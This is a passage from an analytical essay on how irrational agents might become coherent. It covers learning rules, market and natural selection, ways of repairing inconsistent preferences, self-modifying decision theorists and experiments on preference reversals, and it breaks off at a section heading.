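Oesterheld and colleagues construct boundedly rational inductive agents with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises the agent for following it, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

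The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total of these allowances, which is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. So for one of the two conditions, we can say how close the agent must be to meeting it by a given round. But suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.5, and the tenth would reliably earn 0.6. The tenth receives only 1/(100*n*) in round *n* and can't outbid the first until it has accumulated more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

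Larger allowances would shorten the wait. If they fell in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, the tenth hypothesis would get its chance after about 660 rounds, but the limit on overestimation after 1,000 rounds would rise to 0.10. Both versions satisfy the same theorem, so we can infer very little about how an agent behaves at any particular time from the fact that it will be rational in the limit.

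In every model, someone also has to give the agent its learning rule. The theorems assume an agent that already follows the rule, and none shows that a faulty agent would adopt it. Given the chance to rewrite itself to explore more, the agent with the dogmatic prior would refuse, because it would expect the new version to pull lever 2 and go to hell. The rule also limits how good the agent can become. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from some trivial cases, their agent needs more computation than the hypotheses it covers, so it is rational only in comparison with simpler rules.

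Finally, each rule needs a fixed measure of success. Multiplicative weights uses a numerical loss for each strategy, a logical inductor uses the published theorems, and the other agents use a reward. A learner can use such a measure to improve its performance, but not to find out what it should want.

What the flat-hunter learns depends on how its loss is defined. When its loss was the money it paid, it learned to refuse swaps. If its designer instead scores each decision by the agent's own preference between its current flat and the one offered, with a loss of 1 for keeping the flat it likes less and 0 for swapping, refusing always has the higher loss. The same theorem then guarantees that the agent will accept all but about 19 of 1,000 offers, paying for each swap as it cycles through the same flats.

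## Selection among rational and irrational agents

A population can become more rational without any member changing, if the rational members come to outnumber the others or control more of the resources. A town's restaurants may serve better food than they did ten years ago because the bad ones closed, even if no cook has improved. Such selection is one of the three routes by which Grace thought coherence arguments could affect real agents.

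### Firms that never learned to maximise profits

Economics textbooks assume that firms maximise profits, though few managers make the necessary calculations. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm's survival depends on the profit it actually makes, whether through skill or luck. Three years later, Milton Friedman argued that this natural selection helps to justify treating firms as profit maximisers. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection can only work on the kinds of behaviour already present, so it cannot favour profit maximisers if there are none. Alchian knew this, and compared competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all of them are loafing.

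In the simplest models, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, the profit maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate. But the argument weakens once profits depend on chance. Suppose a firm starts with a reserve of 5, and each year it gains 1 with probability 0.6 or loses 1 with probability 0.4. If it pays its owners everything above 5, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. If it keeps all its earnings, its chance of ever going bankrupt is only about 13 per cent. Owners who would rather have money sooner may be right to take the dividends, but selection favours the firm that keeps its earnings. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved more generally in 1999 that the rules that maximise expected profits are not the ones that maximise the chance of long-run survival.

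A further problem is that prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. A method of production that is profitable while rare may stop being profitable once common. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that selection may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

### Two traders and a repeated bet

The market selection hypothesis applies the same idea to investors. It holds that wealth flows to the traders with the most accurate beliefs until they determine prices.

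Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 in every round. An accurate trader believes this, and an inaccurate trader believes the probability is 0.5. Each starts with 50 and bets all of it in proportion to its beliefs, so the accurate trader puts 30 on the event and 20 against it, while the inaccurate trader puts 25 on each. The traders then split the pot of 100 in proportion to their stakes on the actual outcome. If the event happens, the accurate trader gets 30/55 of the pot, or about 54.5. If it doesn't, the accurate trader gets 20/45, or about 44.4.

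The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is therefore multiplied by 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each round by

```
0.6 × ln 1.2  +  0.4 × ln 0.8  ≈  0.020
```

After 100 typical rounds, in which the event happens 60 times, the accurate trader holds about 7.5 times as much as the inaccurate one. Bad luck can still leave the accurate trader behind over 100 rounds, with a chance of 18 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

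The price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens is the share of the pot staked on that event. The price is 0.55 at the start and about 0.59 after 100 typical rounds. The market's estimate has moved most of the way to the true probability, although neither trader has changed its beliefs.

An accurate trader takes much longer to pull ahead when the other trader's error is small. If the inaccurate trader believed 0.59 instead of 0.5, the accurate trader would need about 9,700 typical rounds to build up the same lead. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) derives similar results for a Bayesian learner whose prior is off by a small amount ε. Against a perfect Bayesian, the faulty one can expect to hold more than half the wealth for a time of order 1/ε². Against a learner whose regret grows with the square root of time, as in the bound for multiplicative weights, that time is of order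 1/ε⁴. If ε is 0.01, these times are roughly ten thousand and a hundred million rounds, up to a constant factor. A slightly mistaken Bayesian may therefore stay richer for longer than any real market lasts, even against a learner that makes no permanent mistake.

### The conditions for market selection

The accurate trader wins partly because of how it bets. Wealth grows fastest when a trader bets it in proportion to the true probabilities, a policy gamblers call the Kelly rule. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything if all traders save at the same rate. If nobody follows this rule, the most accurate traders may not become the richest.

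For example, suppose a third trader also knows that the probability is 0.6 but wants to maximise its expected wealth. It has too little money to affect the price. As long as a ticket sells for 0.55, it bets all its money on the event each round, which raises its expected wealth by 9 per cent a round. The chance that it has any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 per cent. Although its beliefs are correct and it maximises expected utility, the inaccurate trader will almost certainly stay in the market longer.

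Saving also matters. If the accurate trader spends 3 per cent of its wealth after each round and the inaccurate trader spends nothing, after 100 typical rounds the accurate trader holds about a third as much as the inaccurate one.

Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose how much to save and how to invest it. They found that traders with accurate beliefs drive out the rest under these main conditions:

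- Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on wealth in every possible future state of the world.
- Traders are equally patient, so they discount the future at the same rate.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.
- Each trader maximises expected utility by its own beliefs, and would give up almost anything to avoid having nothing at all. This excludes the reckless trader.

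Attitudes to risk then make no difference to who survives, because traders with different fixed beliefs disagree completely about the distant future. The inaccurate trader is certain that, over an endless series of rounds, the event will happen half the time. It gives probability 0 to every future in which the event happens 60 per cent of the time, so it is willing to sell all its claims on wealth in those futures. The accurate trader buys them, and one of those futures occurs.

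In the same theory, Bayesian traders whose priors include the truth survive at the expense of comparable traders who are not Bayesians. Among these Bayesians, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage in the market.

When markets are incomplete, these conclusions can fail. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. In a complete market, a rational trader could sell exactly the claims that the optimists overvalue. If that trade isn't available, the high price may make investing so unattractive that the rational trader sensibly saves less. Blume and Easley show that the rational traders can then disappear because they saved too little, while the optimists survive.

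Selecting the best trader can make prices worse. If an event's true probability is 0.6 and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.5 and 0.7, the price starts at the correct 0.6. The first trader's error costs slightly less in log wealth, so that trader ends up with nearly all the money and the price approaches 0.5, though luck may hide this for tens of thousands of rounds. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate agent removes whatever accuracy a market gains from opposite biases cancelling out.

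### Optimists who take more risk

Suppose several traders can repeatedly bet at even odds on something that wins with probability 0.6. They are all very cautious, with a utility of −1/W⁴ for wealth W, but they hold different beliefs about the probability of winning. The table shows what fraction of its wealth each trader stakes and how that wealth changes over 100 typical rounds.

| Believed chance of winning | Share of wealth staked | Final wealth as a multiple of the start |
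|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 4% | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 11% | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 43% | 0.36 |

A stake of 20 per cent would make wealth grow fastest, multiplying it by 7.5. The accurate trader stakes less because it cares more about avoiding losses than about growth. A moderately optimistic trader stakes closer to 20 per cent, while an extremely optimistic one stakes far more than that.

The odds in this example are fixed, but Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that an optimist can also win when traders set prices themselves. In their model, a rational and an irrational trader share a stock and care only about their wealth on the final date. Suppose both are as cautious as the traders in the table, and the stock's dividend grows at an average of 12 per cent with a volatility of 18 per cent. If the irrational trader expects growth between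 12 and about 38 per cent, its share of the wealth approaches 100 per cent as the final date moves further away. The rational trader outlasts it only if the irrational trader is pessimistic or expects even faster growth than that. If both have logarithmic utility, the rational trader already invests for the fastest growth, and the irrational one never survives.

Markets in this model are complete, so incomplete markets do not explain the result. The result does depend on traders spending nothing until the end and on an economy that can grow without limit. In a later paper, *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) let traders spend along the way. They find that the hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or the traders' relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, is bounded, but can fail otherwise.

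Irrational traders can also affect prices after losing nearly all their money, so the survival of rational traders doesn't guarantee rational prices. In a simple example in the earlier paper, adding a trader with a vanishingly small share of the wealth halves the price of a stock relative to a bond. The trader spends most of its money on claims that pay out when the stock's dividend is low, and even small purchases of these claims move prices a great deal.

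### Animals that seem to choose in circles

*Agency and Coherence*, an informal essay, presents an evolutionary argument for coherence that does not depend on markets. In its hypothetical example, self-copying creatures have random reflexes. Some change their surroundings from A to B, from B to C and back to A, which wastes their effort. Others never undo their own work, so they reach useful states more often and leave more copies. Once these coherent creatures are common, they start to exploit the incoherent ones.

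One reader replied that coherence takes time. Suppose a coherent creature needs 1 unit of time per step, while a careless one needs 0.99 units but has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step. On any task of up to 68 steps, the careless creature has a better than even chance of finishing first without a mistake.

Selection can also favour choices that merely look incoherent. Imagine a bird with two hours left before dark. An hour of eating berries provides 5 units of energy, and the bush will still be there in the second hour. A nut provides 8 units but takes both hours to open. A swarm of insects provides 7 units in an hour and then disappears. The bird chooses as follows:

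1. Berries or nut: two hours of berries provide 10 units and the nut provides 8, so it takes the berries.
2. Nut or insects: the nut provides 8 units. The insects provide 7 and leave too little time for the nut, so it takes the nut.
3. Insects or berries: eating the insects first and then the berries provides 12 units. Eating only berries provides 10, so it takes the insects.

A bird picks berries over a nut, the nut over insects, and insects over berries. An observer who records only its first choices will conclude that its preferences are circular, but each choice gets the bird the most food possible.

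McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, prove that an animal maximising its long-run rate of food gain can choose intransitively in this way. According to the University of Bristol, where they worked, the result assumes that the present options help predict what will be available soon and that the foods don't all take the same time to handle. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that choices can also be intransitive when an option the animal doesn't take serves as insurance against a run of bad luck.

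The economist Herbert Gintis objects in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that such cases only seem to violate transitivity, because there are more than three options. He is right about the bird, which is choosing among plans and ranks them consistently: insects then berries, berries twice, the nut, and insects alone. A trader couldn't use it as a money pump either. If the bird had only the berries, worth 10 units, it would not give anything up to exchange them for the insects alone, worth 7. The biologists' result therefore does not prove that selection favours real incoherence, but it does show that we can't infer incoherence from an animal's choices without knowing what it expects to happen next.

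Some animals lose food through their choices, at least in laboratories. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options with delayed, uncertain rewards. The birds preferred the option less likely to deliver food if it signalled the outcome early, though they could not use the information. In the wild, the same preference would get a predator more food, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can chase another. The starlings have evolved a rule that works in their usual surroundings, and selecting for a different one would take a long series of such experiments in which the birds' choices affected their breeding.

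Selection may also have no single winner. In a standard model of conflict over food, Hawks fight and Doves share or retreat. A Hawk gets a payoff of 2 against a Dove and −1 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 1 against another Dove and 0 against a Hawk. Under the replicator equation, the usual model of such selection, each type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* shows that the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. The average payoff is then 0.5, though it would be 1 if everyone were a Dove. In other games the population never settles. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, each of which outcompetes one type and loses to the other, so their numbers rise and fall in a cycle.

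### Markets full of random traders

A market can look rational even if no one in it is rational and selection has had no time to act. Gary Becker gave an early example in 1962. Suppose every shopper has 100 to spend on apples and bread, and picks at random from all the ways of spending it. If apples cost 1 each, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 100 of them, and the average is 50. If the price rises to 2, the most anyone can buy is 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls when the price rises, as economic theory predicts, but this happens because the shoppers have limited money, not because of their preferences.

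Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an auction with programs that bid at random. Buyers and sellers could make offers at any time, but no buyer could pay more than the goods were worth to it and no seller could accept less than its costs. This restriction was enough for the traders to achieve close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

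A small example shows why. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of 2 and 8. The best outcome is for the buyer who values it at 10 to trade with the seller whose cost is 2, for a total gain of 8. If trading continues until no more trades are possible, the worst outcome is that this buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 8 and the other buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 2. The gains are then 2 and 4, which is still 75 per cent of the possible total. The rule against trading at a loss prevents the costliest mistakes, and the experimenters built that small piece of rationality into the market. An economist who measured only the total gain could not tell these programs from careful bargainers.

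### Selecting agents and serving their goals

Selection in a market favors agents that keep and increase their wealth, and selection in nature favors those that survive and reproduce. Coherence spreads only when incoherence, on balance, makes agents worse at these things. The reckless trader, the dividend-paying firm and the cautious bettor all lose out to rivals without making any mistake by their own standards.

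The cautious bettor with the correct belief values a round at its usual stake of 4 per cent as much as a certain gain of 0.4 per cent of its wealth. A round at the optimist's stake of 11 per cent is as bad for it as a certain loss of 0.8 per cent, so it would rather not bet at all than bet that much. Copying the optimist would probably make it richer, but would be irrational given its utility function. Selection favours the optimist anyway, which is why selection could, as Krueger suggested, cross limits that self-improvement cannot.

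Selection also does not determine what an inconsistent agent should want. Suppose traders bankrupt every flat-hunter with circular preferences, leaving only agents that rank flats by commute alone. The remaining agents are all consistent, but nobody has worked out which flat would have been best for an agent that also cared about rent and size.

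## Which rational agent an irrational one would become

The flat-hunter might become consistent because of its losses, by rewriting itself, or because a designer changes it. In each case, reversing any one of its three preferences would break the circle.

| Preference it reverses | Resulting ranking | Same as ranking by |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | rent |
| A over B | B, C, A | size |
| B over C | C, A, B | commute |

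A trader could not money-pump any of these three agents, yet each has a different favourite flat. The irrational agent could also become indifferent between all three flats. The axioms of expected utility allow all four repairs.

### Ways of choosing a repair

One could pick the repair that changes the fewest preferences. That doesn't help the flat-hunter, because each of the three rankings needs one change, but it does help in some cases with more options. Suppose an agent's comparisons of four flats all fit the ranking A, B, C, D, except that it prefers D to A. Reversing that one preference removes every circle, and no other single change does. But this method gives every preference equal weight, and the agent might care most about its preference for D over A.

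The agent could instead give up its weakest preference. Suppose the flat-hunter would pay 5 to have A instead of B, 3 to have B instead of C, and 1 to have C instead of A. Dropping the last preference leaves the ranking A, B, C.

A statistician might treat the three sums as imperfect measurements of the differences in value between the flats. For a consistent agent, the differences would add up to 0 around the circle, but these add up to 9. Subtracting 3 from each gives 2, 0 and −2, the nearest consistent figures by squared error. By this method, A is worth 2 more than either of the others, and the agent is indifferent between B and C. The two methods rank B and C differently, though both use the same strengths of preference.

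The result can also be path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which the agent meets its conflicts as well as on its starting point. Suppose the agent settles each comparison the first time it comes up and never contradicts an earlier decision. If an estate agent shows it A and B on Monday and B and C on Tuesday, it settles on A over B and B over C, so it must rank A above C, reversing its original preference for C over A. If it sees B and C first and then C and A, it ranks them B, C, A. It always reverses whichever preference it meets last, so the estate agent can determine the ranking by choosing the order of the viewings.

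Finally, the agent could reflect on why it had these preferences. It was weighing rent, size and commute equally. If it gives each flat 3 points for coming first on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, all three flats get 6 points. To break the tie, it has to decide how much a shorter commute is worth in rent or floor space. Its old preferences didn't settle this, so it would have to create part of the answer as it reflected.

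### Preferences that change as time passes

An agent can also have preferences that are consistent on any one day but conflict with those it has later. Suppose an agent values a future payment at

```
amount / (1 + delay in days)
```

The agent can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. On day 0, it values these at 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so it plans to wait for the larger payment. On day 30, it values them at 100 and 55, so it takes the 100. It has learned nothing new, and its formula hasn't changed.

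Strotz (1955) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that an agent that cares less about a pleasure the further away it is will keep to its plans only if each extra day of delay reduces the pleasure's weight by the same proportion. For example, an agent might choose between 100 and 110 a day later. If it multiplies by 0.95 for each day of delay, it treats the 110 as equal to 104.5 and waits. If it multiplies by 0.90, it treats the 110 as equal to 99 and takes the 100, and either way it never changes its mind. With the formula above, by contrast, a day's delay halves the value of a payment due now but takes only about 3 per cent off one due in a month.

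Strotz describes two strategies for an agent that foresees the conflict. With precommitment, it removes its later options or sets up a penalty for using them. Our agent would pay up to 0.21 on day 0 to bind itself to wait. With consistent planning, it discards every plan it knows it won't follow and picks the best of the rest. Our agent knows it will take the 100 on day 30, so it plans on that from the start.

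A commitment helps only if the agent can't buy its way out. Suppose a trader sells the agent a commitment for 0.20 on day 0, then unexpectedly offers to release the agent from it for 44 on day 30. The agent will accept both offers and pay a total of 44.20 for a choice it could have made for free.

If the agent can bind itself permanently, the result depends on when it first gets the chance:

| Day | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 | What it would bind itself to do |
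|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 | Wait |
| 20 | 9.09 | 9.17 | Wait |
| 21 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Either |
| 22 | 11.11 | 11.00 | Take the 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 55 | Take the 100 |

An agent that learns on day 20 how to rewrite itself will make sure that it waits, while an otherwise identical agent that learns on day 22 will make sure that it doesn't. Both will then be consistent about this choice, but each will have made permanent the preference it happened to have at the time.

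The agent could also replace its whole formula with a constant daily rate, but it would have to choose the rate. Strotz considers matching it to the agent's impatience at the present moment. For our agent, a payment would then lose about 63 per cent of its value with each day of delay. The agent would value 100 a month from now at about a hundred-billionth, compared with 3.23 under its old formula. If it instead matched the rate to its impatience about payments a month away, a payment would lose only about 3 per cent a day, and the agent would wait for the 110. Strotz asks why the rate at the present moment should be the appropriate one.

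He also asks which date's preferences should count when a person's preferences change. He compares the person to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies, and the next brother takes over with different favourites. As a practical matter, Strotz would let people bind themselves for periods that start a couple of years ahead, because they can judge between two distant dates without being tempted by either. The same reasoning favours our agent's preference on day 0. But Strotz describes the ethical issues as "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

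### The successor of a causal decision theorist

The date of a rewrite can also affect an agent's decision rule. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each action by what it would cause and holds fixed everything the action can't influence. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why such an agent may want to stop following this rule.

Suppose the agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy's, so the agent assumes some fixed probability *p* that the copy will cooperate. The expected value is then 2*p* for cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons in the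 same way, so both defect and each get 1.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself before anyone copies it. The copy will inherit the new program, so installing one that cooperates causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite. But if the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, the rewrite won't affect the copy, so the agent stays as it is and gets 1. The agent has the same utility function in both cases.

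Theorists call the program that such an agent would install "Son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how this program behaves in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is in them, so it usually gets only $1,000.

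Son of CDT takes only the closed box if the predictor examined it after its code was written. If the predictor instead examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would build, Son of CDT takes both boxes. If the predictor examines the agent on Wednesday, an agent that rewrote itself on Monday gets $1 million, while one that waits until Friday gets $1,000. The difference is permanent because every later successor keeps the time of that first rewrite as the cutoff.

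This leaves the agent open to anyone who has its original code. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer with that code can release a virus that will cost the agent and the blackmailer at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release it only if it can tell from the code that the agent would pay. The agent can rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides, and it would do best as an agent that refuses. But the blackmailer is studying the old code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that. The agent therefore leaves itself able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid a rewrite that would make it refuse.

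Many decision theorists think the original agent is rational to defect against a copy of itself, because cooperating wouldn't change what the copy did. On their view, the agent rewrites itself because it happens to be in circumstances where a different rule does better, just as someone might rationally take a pill that made them irrational if the payment was high enough. So theorists disagree both about whether the rewrite makes the agent more rational and about which rule it should end up with.

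*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a rule that an agent would not want to replace. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in copies and in a predictor's model of it. It therefore cooperates with its copy and refuses to pay the blackmailer. The claim of stability covers only "fair" problems, roughly those that reward agents for what they do and not for which theory they follow, and is qualified by "so far as we know". Even if the claim is right, a causal decision theorist would instead adopt Son of CDT, and its successors would keep that rule. So two agents could settle permanently on different rules because they started from different ones.

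### Proposals for a privileged endpoint

Philosophers have long looked for an idealised version of a person whose preferences would have special authority. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a state he called reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by comparing their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revising either until they fit together.

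The flat-hunter could reach reflective equilibrium in several ways, because more than one set of judgements and principles can fit together well. It could adopt the principle that commute matters most and revise its preference for B over C. It could instead put rent or size first and revise whichever preference conflicts with that. It could even keep all three preferences and the principle that the better flat is the one that wins on most counts, but reject the principle that preferences should never form a circle.

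Other philosophers define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want, because actual preferences are sometimes a poor guide. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Norlin's (1995) review describes full-information accounts as holding that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellect. Her fully informed self acts as an "Ideal Advisor". In Peter Railton's version, the advisor says what it would want the actual person to want, because the actual person may need things, such as a textbook, that a fully informed person would not.

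David Sobel had earlier argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that such theories are unworkable. In his view, the limitations that full information would remove are part of what enables people to value things as they do. Suppose the adviser has to learn what life is like as a monk and as a trader. The order may affect its judgment, since trading may seem vulgar after life as a monk, and the monastery may seem dull after trading. It could forget each life before starting the next, but then it would have nothing to compare.

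Connie Rosati argues, as Norlin reports, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed every possible life may have become so different from the actual person that the person has no special reason to follow its advice. Rosati also doubts that one person could fully appreciate all those lives, because a person's character affects what they can appreciate. These objections are strong against a single, all-knowing adviser but weaker against modest corrections, such as telling the woman that she and her sweetheart are incompatible.

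*On the limits of idealized values* lists several other idealisations, including removing biases, a long process of argument, and voting or betting between representatives of different points of view. These idealisations may give different results, and an agent that asks an idealised self to choose between them must first choose how to idealise that self.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, deals with disagreement differently. He suggested that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

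Suppose we treat the flat-hunter's three repaired versions as its possible extrapolations. If a fourth flat is worse than the others on rent, size and commute, all three versions rank it last, so the flat-hunter can safely rule it out. The versions agree about nothing else. A majority vote among them doesn't help, because it would restore the original circle of preferences, as can happen on a company board.

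Stuart Armstrong gave up the search for a uniquely correct answer. He proposed a procedure for constructing a utility function from a person's many partial preferences, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor, all else being equal. The procedure takes these preferences from the person's mental models, gives each a weight and adds them up. It also uses the person's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* uses the procedure to construct a single utility function for a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

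Adjusting the weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose the flat-hunter sees its preference for A over B as stingy and wants to be less stingy. If this cuts the preference's strength from 5 to 0.5, that preference becomes the weakest of the three. If the flat-hunter then gives up its weakest preference, it will rank the flats B, C, A, so A falls from first place to last.

Armstrong acknowledges that his procedure involves arbitrary choices. It applies to a person at or around a particular time, so choosing the date is a problem, as it is for Strotz's agent. Averaging over a short period gives momentary urges more influence, while averaging over a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift. He hopes that any reasonable version would at least avoid disasters, which is a more achievable aim than finding the one correct endpoint. People may still reject the result. Armstrong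 expects that if a machine tells someone "this is what you really prefer", the person will almost inevitably answer no.

All these proposals could also be aiming for the wrong kind of result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that expected utility theory is the right standard for people or AI systems, and argues that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If rent and commute can't be, the best way to repair the flat-hunter's preferences may be to leave some of the flats unranked.

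### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an irrational agent's behaviour alone can't establish what it wanted all along, so we can't avoid these choices just by observing the agent more closely.

An agent can be divided into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all its biases and errors. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent will do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

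The agent binds itself on day 0 to wait for the 110, but takes the 100 on day 30 if it has had no chance to bind itself. Each row of the table accounts for all of this behavior.

| What it wants | How well it chooses | What would be an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The larger payment | Well in advance, badly on the day | Always waiting |
| The earlier payment | Badly in advance, well on the day | Never binding itself to wait |
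| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly | Nothing |
| To avoid doing exactly what it does | As badly as possible | Doing anything else |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of actions | Nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last three, although they seem absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that contains an agent's true goals and planner needs only a short addition to generate the agent's behaviour, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the true explanation. Each of the last three explanations consists of the behaviour plus another short addition, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

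We can't even tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour. We might describe the agent as a planner that pursues a goal with certain biases. We could then reverse the goal and also make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever goal it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such additions and reversals are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find sensible are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for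 wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider all the philosophical proposals, including reflective equilibrium, underdefined and disputed.

The uncertainty matters to anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. Whatever a helper does, at least one goal that fits the agent's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss. To do better, the helper needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong's procedure for combining preferences relies on one such assumption, that a person's preferences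 are in their mental models and not in their behaviour.

The measures of inconsistency described at the start need much less information. Afriat's index can show that an agent's purchases have become more consistent without anyone knowing which goods it wanted. But whether the change helped the agent get what it wanted depends on which of its earlier choices were mistakes. Reading the agent's code doesn't always reveal this, since an engineer who opened the flat-hunter's program would find three stored preferences and nothing to mark one of them as the error.

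## Evidence from people and from AI models

According to the money-pump argument, losses should push an inconsistent agent towards consistency, and experimenters can test this on people. One common inconsistency, which psychologists call a preference reversal, involves two bets. Bet A offers a small chance of a large prize, and bet B offers a good chance of a modest one. In one interview, a person preferred B to A but valued A at 550 points and B at 400. A trader could sell this person A for 550, give them B in exchange for A, and buy B back for 400, leaving them with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

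The interviewer pointed out the contradiction and suggested a lower price for A. The person replied that A was not worth less, so noticing the contradiction did not immediately resolve it.

### Losses and trading experience

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) used trades like these to take money from people who had reversed their preferences. After a few rounds, the reversals largely disappeared.

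Other experiments suggest that losing money is only one of several remedies. In one, people bid for the bets in repeated auctions with immediate feedback. They reversed their preferences in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. In another, people watched a series of lotteries before making any decisions, and this removed the reversals. People may have needed to learn what the bets were like more than they needed a penalty for inconsistency.

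All these people kept facing the same kind of bet, so the results are weak evidence about their other choices or how long the improvement lasted. But in 2003 the economists Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people who had lost money through reversals in a market also became more consistent in a separate, hypothetical choice.

Also in 2003, the economist John List published experiments he had run at a sports memorabilia show. He gave each of 74 dealers and 74 ordinary collectors one of two items at random and let them exchange it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have traded. About 45 per cent of the dealers did, but only 23 per cent of the collectors did. Among the collectors, 47 per cent of the frequent traders made the exchange, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

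People who trade readily may become frequent traders, so this comparison does not prove that trading changed anyone. List returned to some of his participants about a year later and found that those who had gained experience had become more willing to trade. In 2004 he reported that experienced traders were also more willing to exchange mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not deal in. But reluctance to trade is a mild fault, if it is one at all. An agent with a gap in its preferences could also keep whichever item it was given, without losing money.

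In 2008, List and Daniel Millimet reported that market experience made people's choices more consistent, as measured by a revealed-preference test like the one economists have applied to grocery records. They also ran markets with more than 380 participants aged 6 to 18. Even when every buyer had failed the test, trading approached the point where supply equals demand. An orderly market was therefore poor evidence that its traders were rational, as it was with the programs that bid at random.

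### Schooling and training

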